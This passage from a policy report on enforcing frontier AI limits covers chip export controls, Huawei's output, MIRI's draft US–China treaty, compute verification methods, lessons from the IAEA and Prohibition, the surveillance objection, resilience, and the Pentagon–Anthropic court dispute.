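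Congress could make the policy harder to reverse by putting it in a statute, as the AI Overwatch Act would for Blackwell-class chips. A statute would make the American threat more believable but also make it harder for a president to offer relief to a government that had begun to comply.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

Export controls stop working if China can make good enough chips itself. In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. By October he put the share at zero.

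Huawei has taken much of that business. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, introduced in 2025, links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the system could do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system, while using 3.9 times as much power. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, which is expensive but practical in a country with plenty of electricity.

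The number of chips is a tighter limit. Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all were 910Cs, their combined capacity would equal that of about 160,000 H100s, a third of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in that year. Other estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher, partly because the company had stockpiled components that TSMC made for it before the supply was cut off. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

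One reading is that the export controls created a competitor to Nvidia. They guaranteed Chinese companies a market, and each restriction on Nvidia sent more customers and engineers to Huawei. If that is right, the United States is giving up its influence over Chinese developers to delay them by a few years.

The other reading is that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway and the controls have kept it small. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chip output had about 5% of the computing capacity of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to 2% by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed and gone back to Nvidia's.

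When Washington relaxed the rules, Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025 and its H200s in 2026, which supports the second reading. If China were building its own chips only because it couldn't get American ones, it should have welcomed both. Selling more Nvidia chips is therefore unlikely to make China give up building its own.

Huawei's share of the world market matters little for a ban on frontier training, however. Even on Kessler's low estimate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would have been about 6% of Huawei's output for 2025, so the Chinese government could have assembled a cluster of that size without smuggled chips. Export controls can keep Chinese developers short of computing, but only an agreement that China wants to keep could stop a state project that gets first claim on domestic production.

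### How a treaty would work

The most detailed plan for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. They believe that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods could kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary.

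The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that, so the ban would cover models well behind today's frontier. Anyone could train below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Between the two limits, a developer would have to submit its code, data and estimated compute in advance, and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

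Governments would also have to find existing chips and move them to monitored sites. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would be allowed only at those sites. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just below that limit would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* says that the limits are meant to exempt most household and personal use, but a single rack of recent Nvidia chips can exceed the cluster limit.

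The draft also restricts research, since better methods would otherwise make the compute limits useless. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 people, few enough to monitor. But they say a small group working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

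An executive council of the United States and China would govern the treaty, and other powers could join it later. The council would approve challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that another country suspects. Any new decision the council takes itself would require consensus. If that rule applies to challenge inspections, either government could block a visit to its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies. The draft protects their work by forbidding members to interfere with satellites and similar methods.

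Countries that refused to join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If any country, member or not, began a dangerous project, the other members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt it. Abecassis describes the arrangement elsewhere as a defensive military coalition, so these means presumably include force.

The responses would have to come quickly because the draft lets members keep their chips. A government could expel the inspectors from a monitored site and start training the same day. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would pass the treaty's limit in about seven hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. Sanctions take much longer than that to have any effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger and note that destroying the chips and factories could extend the delay to a decade or more, but they decided against it because they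 wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

The short delay also lets the United States and China retaliate quickly against each other. A government that openly broke the treaty would know that its rival could restart training within days, leaving it only a brief lead. This may deter a government that wants an advantage over its rival more than it wants the technology. Deterrence fails if a few days' lead looks decisive, and if the rival does retaliate, both countries will be racing again.

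Force is a believable threat mostly against weaker countries. A bombing raid could destroy a data centre, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could attack the other's data centres without risking a war that might kill hundreds of millions of people. Scher and colleagues would answer that a superintelligence could kill everyone. Their argument holds only if leaders are confident that the targeted project is close to building one, and evidence about a secret foreign laboratory will rarely be clear enough to justify that confidence.

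### Checking compliance with less trust

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would show each other's inspectors a great deal. Other researchers are looking for ways to check compliance without exposing a developer's models, data or code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six mostly independent ways to verify compliance with an international AI agreement. Chips could keep a secure record of what they compute. Devices attached to the cables between chips could compare the data passing through with the work a developer has declared. Sensors could measure power use to check whether it matches the declared work. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

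A government could start using the last three almost immediately, though nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff and a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect the hardware methods to remain vulnerable to circumvention until researchers solve a long list of problems. China would have little reason to trust a monitoring feature inside an American chip, and the United States would feel the same about a Chinese device in its data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather evidence that a known cluster ran only its declared work, without a processor that both countries have to trust.

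These methods suit a narrower agreement than MIRI's. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their system would not cover a 16-chip cluster. They think governments could use it to verify, for example, that a company had tested whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing it. It could also replace some export bans, because a seller that could check how a foreign customer used its chips would have less reason to refuse the sale.

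Hidden sites would still have to be found, a problem the fingerprinting paper does not address. It would also remain unclear what happens to a government caught cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* does not address enforcement either, and suggests that the United States might not need an agreement if export controls and very strong security for model weights preserved its lead. Relying on those measures looks unwise after the policy reversals of 2025 and 2026, and while most laboratories remain below the security level needed to stop a leading state from stealing weights.

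### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects the facilities of governments that might cheat. In the mid-2020s, its roughly 280 inspectors made about 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year, covering more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. This safeguards work cost about €160 million a year from the regular budget, or about €123,000 per location, plus voluntary contributions.

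Inspecting every data centre above 10 megawatts at the same rate per site would cost about €163 million a year if the high estimate of 1,325 sites is right. Any large government could afford that alone. Inspecting 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts would cost about €3.7 billion a year and require about 6,500 inspectors. MIRI's limit would cover even smaller sites.

The agency has done well at accounting for declared nuclear material and much worse at finding secret programmes.

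| Country | How the secret work came to light |
|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspections after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |
| North Korea | IAEA samples in 1992 contradicted its declaration |
| Iran | An exile group revealed the Natanz enrichment site in 2002; Western governments revealed the one at Fordow in 2009 |
| Libya | Its government admitted the programme in 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States |
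| Syria | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007 |

All five countries belonged to the NPT, but the agency's own measurements exposed the deception in only one. Iraq did secret work in undeclared buildings at the same complex that inspectors were visiting. The failure there led to stronger rules in 1997, which let inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples in countries that accept the rules.

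Detection also didn't settle how to respond. North Korea refused further inspections, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. The strikes damaged the programme but also ended much of the monitoring, and inspectors could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were.

AI development is harder to inspect than a nuclear program. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a chip keeps no physical trace of the model it trained. A country can also keep a copy of a model it hands over, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Finally, nuclear material has few users, whereas millions of AI chips do ordinary commercial work.

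An AI treaty would differ from the NPT most in who has to accept inspections. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, and the IAEA inspects only what they volunteer. An AI treaty would have to bind the United States and China first. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, because two rivals inspected each other. But their inspectors counted missiles and launchers, which are far easier to tell apart from civilian equipment than one kind of computation is from another.

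### Where diplomacy stands

No government has agreed to anything like the MIRI draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. China and the United States took one small step of this kind in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

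The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 went further on paper. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert system could still be useful without them, since an incident at OpenAI or Anthropic may alert everyone else to a danger. But the call does not restrain the United States or China, and any limit on training would depend on both governments.

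Other leaders are trying to persuade governments that do not cooperate to join international agreements on AI. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (November 2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, including independent checks and incident disclosure, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in "We need to draw a line in the sand" (November 2026). Both the United States and China belong to the G20. But on 19 November, the day his administration's new chip controls took effect, Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations"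 (November 2026).

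## Keeping enforcement lawful, fair and accepted

Rules cost much less to enforce when most of the people they cover believe that the rules and their enforcers deserve obedience. This belief is called legitimacy. People who hold it answer questions, report their own mistakes and hand over records without a court order, so investigators can spend their time on the rest.

Suppose an authority investigates 20 incidents a year, and each investigation takes a fifth of a staff-year if the developer supplies its logs within days, or two staff-years if the developer contests every request. The authority needs four staff-years for all 20 investigations if every developer cooperates, and 22 if developers contest every request in half of them.

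Legitimacy also reduces the penalty needed for deterrence. If a violation is worth $10 million to a company and has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, deterring it normally takes a penalty of more than $50 million. But if the executives would give up $6 million to avoid breaking a rule they consider fair, the expected penalty only has to exceed the remaining $4 million, so any penalty above $20 million is enough.

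### Why people obey the law

The psychologist Tom Tyler did the best-known research on why people comply with the law. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely they thought they were to get caught, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and courts. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who saw the authorities as legitimate broke the law less often, even after he allowed for their fear of getting caught. Their own moral views mattered even more. Whether people saw the authorities as legitimate depended more on how fairly officials had treated them than on whether they got the result they wanted.

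Much of this evidence is correlational. Law-abiding people may trust the police because they rarely have trouble with them, and habitual offenders may distrust the police because they often do. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that researchers had not shown that treating people more fairly makes them obey the law more.

Experiments on fair treatment by police have given mixed results. Police in Queensland used a courteous, explanatory script at randomly selected roadside breath tests, and drivers who returned a questionnaire thought better of the police. When Scottish police tried something similar, drivers' opinions got slightly worse. David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) studied 120 crime hot spots in three American cities and sent officers trained in fair treatment to half of them. Crime there was 14% lower than in the other half, but residents' views of police legitimacy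 did not measurably change. Fair treatment may therefore reduce crime for reasons other than the one Tyler proposed. It is still worthwhile, but a regulator should not cut its inspectors on the assumption that courtesy will make up for having fewer of them.

### Whether companies behave the same way

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite designed a system of graduated enforcement for companies. A regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it moves up through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and licence suspension, and finally revokes the licence. When the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end in the early stages, where enforcement costs little, because companies know they could eventually lose their licence. Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that punishing a company that is trying to comply breeds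 resentment and teaches it to hide problems.

Studies of real companies support parts of this. Braithwaite and Toni Makkai surveyed 410 chief executives of Australian nursing homes in the early 1990s and found little sign that fear of punishment explained which homes obeyed the rules. Dorothy Thornton and colleagues (2005) surveyed 233 American firms about environmental law and found that 63% had taken some action after hearing that another firm had been punished, mostly to check that their existing procedures worked. Seeing others punished reassured compliant firms that obeying the law was not foolish.

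Punishment still matters, though. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2005 that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill reduced water pollution violations across the state by about two-thirds the following year. Most of the reduction came from other mills, which had learned that the regulator was serious. Companies that want to comply will therefore accept considerable supervision, but they also need to see that competitors who cheat get caught.

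Graduated enforcement suits reporting and testing duties, but it is poorly suited to a ban on dangerous training, because the first violation could cause all the harm the ban is meant to prevent. A regulator enforcing a ban would have to start with some of its most severe sanctions, so it would need better evidence before acting.

### Two bans that lost public consent

National Prohibition of alcohol began in the United States in January 1920, under a constitutional amendment that 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to between 60% and 70% within several years.

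During Prohibition, enforcement grew as compliance fell. Federal agents made about 34,000 arrests in 1921 and 67,000 in 1929. In March 1929 Congress raised the maximum sentence for a first offense of selling liquor from six months to five years. The law let people keep drinking liquor they had bought before the ban, so the rich stocked up beforehand, while raids fell heavily on immigrants, Black Americans and the poor, as the historian Lisa McGirr describes in *The War on Alcohol* (2015). Many agents took bribes.

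The first clear sign of trouble came in 1923, when New York repealed its own Prohibition enforcement law and left most of the work to a small federal force. Juries in New York City had already been refusing to convict. In a 1922 postal poll by the magazine *Literary Digest*, about 61% of respondents wanted to weaken or repeal Prohibition. The sample was unrepresentative, but the poll correctly indicated the direction of public opinion. Repeal took until December 1933, by which time the Depression had also made the lost alcohol taxes hard to do without.

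Cannabis prohibition lasted much longer. Congress passed the modern federal ban in 1970, and in 1973 Oregon stopped jailing people for possessing small amounts. Arrests still rose to a peak of about 873,000 in 2007, nearly nine in ten of them for possession. The American Civil Liberties Union found that in 2010 Black Americans were 3.7 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possession, although the two groups used cannabis at similar rates. It estimated that enforcing the possession laws cost $3.6 billion that year.

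The share of American adults who told Gallup they had tried cannabis rose from 4% in 1969 to 50% in 2023. Support for legalisation rose from 12% to 70% over the same period, passing 50% around 2011. By the end of 2024, 24 states had legalised recreational use, in conflict with federal law.

Both bans punished ordinary people for something many of them enjoyed and considered harmless. Unequal enforcement then made the law look like a way to target particular groups. In both cases, a state withdrew some of its support within about three years. For cannabis, this happened almost four decades before a majority favoured legalisation, so opinion polls would have shown the problem very late. The decisions of juries, prosecutors and local officials were a better guide.

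Frontier AI rules start from a stronger position because they bind about a dozen companies and don't put chatbot users at risk of arrest. Consent would be harder to keep if enforcement took away tools that people rely on. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. An AI regulator should watch for early signs that it is losing consent, such as developers contesting routine requests, fewer companies reporting their own mistakes, and state officials declining to bring cases.

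### The surveillance objection

The most serious objection to strict AI rules is that enforcing them would require more surveillance and central control than a free society should accept. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan develop this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Such an intervention can still be justified but needs a stronger case.

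They argue that controls on dangerous AI capabilities would have to keep expanding. Competitors and open-weight models catch up within months, so a government trying to stop a capability from spreading would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps research publications and researchers' movement. Governments would face the same demands with the next powerful technology. They ask supporters of strict rules to say in advance where they would stop.

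Drafts of such rules lend the objection some support. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor AI researchers as well as chips, because otherwise the authorities would have to monitor ever smaller computers as training methods improved.

The usual reply to concerns about surveillance is that a government can monitor a few companies and data centres without monitoring the public. Chip production is more concentrated than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest when they say AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. An inspector at a large data centre can also measure how much computing a customer uses without reading anyone's conversations.

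How well this reply works depends on the threshold. The table shows how many H100 chips, running at 40% utilisation, could reach each threshold in a year.

| Threshold | H100s needed | What the authorities would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | Large data centres, perhaps one or two thousand worldwide |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | Medium-sized data centres as well |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | Tens of thousands of small data centres |
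| 10^23 FLOP | 8 | Single servers in offices and university laboratories |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1 | Single chips, or a handful of gaming computers |

The reply is convincing at 10^26 FLOP. It is still fairly convincing at 10^25, where nearly all the sites are run by businesses that already deal with tax, fire and planning inspectors. At 10^24, the authorities would need regular reports on cloud customers and a registry that covered small buyers. Many people would tolerate that, but it is surveillance of the wider economy. At 10^23, an eight-chip server in a back office could break the rule, and enforcement would require access to ordinary workplaces. The reply therefore fails somewhere between 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP.

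American law draws a similar line. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, but it has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and selling firearms. A licensed frontier developer might fit that exception, though an office almost certainly wouldn't fit it just because it has a server.

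Better training methods would weaken the reply even if nobody changed the law. If methods improve at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 within three years to give the same protection. Supporters of the rule would then have to accept much wider surveillance or let the protection lapse. The reply also doesn't cover people who run weights they have already downloaded.

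### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid people who reported them. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends extending such defences to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't depend on controlling a model.

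In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that resilience "must become central", as one part of a broad set of defences that includes aligning the models. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, the few months of delay that restrictions can achieve are useful mainly as time to prepare.

Resilience has an enforcement problem too, which its supporters partly acknowledge. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals and 13,000 public school districts. Having an official spend one week a year checking the computer security of each would take about 430 staff, three times the 139 estimated for licensing ten developers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs funding and cooperation from many agencies, and that the federal government has a poor record at this. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and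 Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks.

Resilience also works best when people can recover from the first attack and learn from it, as when a hospital restores its files. Nobody can recover from a catastrophe that kills most of the population, so people who think AI could cause one will want restrictions even if they are burdensome. People who expect serious but limited harms will prefer resilience. Restrictions and resilience can support each other at high thresholds, where supervising a few developers gives everyone else some warning. They compete more at low thresholds, because enforcement would take money, technical staff and public goodwill that resilience also needs.

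### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Even a government that watches only a few companies can abuse its power over them. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best recent test of how American courts treat a national security penalty against an AI developer, although it did not concern a frontier safety rule.

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems.

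Anthropic sued in two courts under two statutes and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted on 27 August that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon and had denied the company a fair hearing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide its services.

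On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block military uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought that weighing a new technology's risks was part of Hegseth's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In April the same court had refused to suspend the supply chain risk designation, partly because the country was at war.

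The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. An army can't base its plans on a tool that might not carry out an order. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, but the Pentagon went much further.

The appeals judges' reasoning could also apply well beyond Anthropic. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large language model is unpredictable to some degree, so the designation would depend on whether the government distrusts the supplier. CCIA, a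 trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning.

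Whichever court is right, other developers now have a reason to be careful about what they tell the government. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A licensing authority with similar discretion could do as much damage by delaying one model. Companies that expect this will disclose less and hire more lawyers, which will make honest supervision more expensive.

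### Unclear bans and public opinion

A vague criminal law creates the same danger, because prosecutors get to decide whom it covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) makes this criticism of the Sanders–Casar bill, arguing that AI already in use has traits the bill would ban, by the sponsors' own account. If hundreds of products break a law on the day it takes effect, officials can't prosecute everyone, and whichever company they choose will suspect a political motive.

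The sponsors could reply that a ban has to cover early warning signs because it would be too late to act once a superintelligence had been built. That is a good reason to restrict further development of systems that show those signs, but a weaker one for threatening people with prison over products they released legally. A transition period and a published test for each forbidden trait would remove most of this problem.

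The public strongly supports regulation in general. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults, including large majorities of both parties, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Pew Research Center found the same year that 58% worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried it would go too far. Concern has continued, judging by AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, "Most adults think AI is developing too fast".

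These polls show that politicians can pass AI rules without much fear of voters. They provide little evidence of whether people would accept enforcement that affected them personally. Prohibition also had broad support before it began. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would give up a model they use every day, or let inspectors into their workplace, to make a ban effective.

### Designing rules that keep consent

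Clear duties are the cheapest protection, because a regulator can check them without arguing over what "reasonable care" means. But companies may do only what the duties require, so officials would have to revise them at least once a year, which might take three or four people.

A right of appeal costs more but need not be expensive. If an authority makes 30 licensing decisions a year, developers appeal three of them, and each appeal takes four officials six weeks, the appeals would take less than two staff-years. Delay is the bigger problem, since a developer could keep running a dangerous model while it appealed. An authority could avoid this by suspending the model at once, with the suspension ending after 14 days unless a judge extends it. The developer would get a prompt hearing, which was one of the things Lin found missing in Anthropic's case and which the court in *Bernstein* had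 wanted for encryption licences.

Publishing enforcement data would help outsiders notice favouritism. An authority could list every application, decision, penalty and settlement, with the reasons and the time taken, and record all contacts between companies and senior officials. Two people could probably maintain these records. The data might help violators work out where inspections are rare, so the authority should publish inspection figures only as yearly totals and keep the choice of sites secret.

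Narrow enforcement saves money and keeps inspectors out of places where the public would resent them, but it misses some violations. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt smaller developers, including the occasional dangerous one, which resilience measures would have to deal with.

Expiry dates force legislators to decide whether a power is still justified. They suit compute thresholds, which become outdated within a few years. But a legislature can let a useful law lapse by accident. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew the federal programme for protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists, and inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 high-risk sites. A violator who expects a lapse can wait for it. It would be safer to let the most intrusive powers, such as unannounced entry and emergency suspension, expire after three years and leave the basic duties to register and report in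 force. The authority would then have to spend perhaps two staff-years out of every three preparing evidence for the renewal, and would have good reason to show that it had used those powers fairly.
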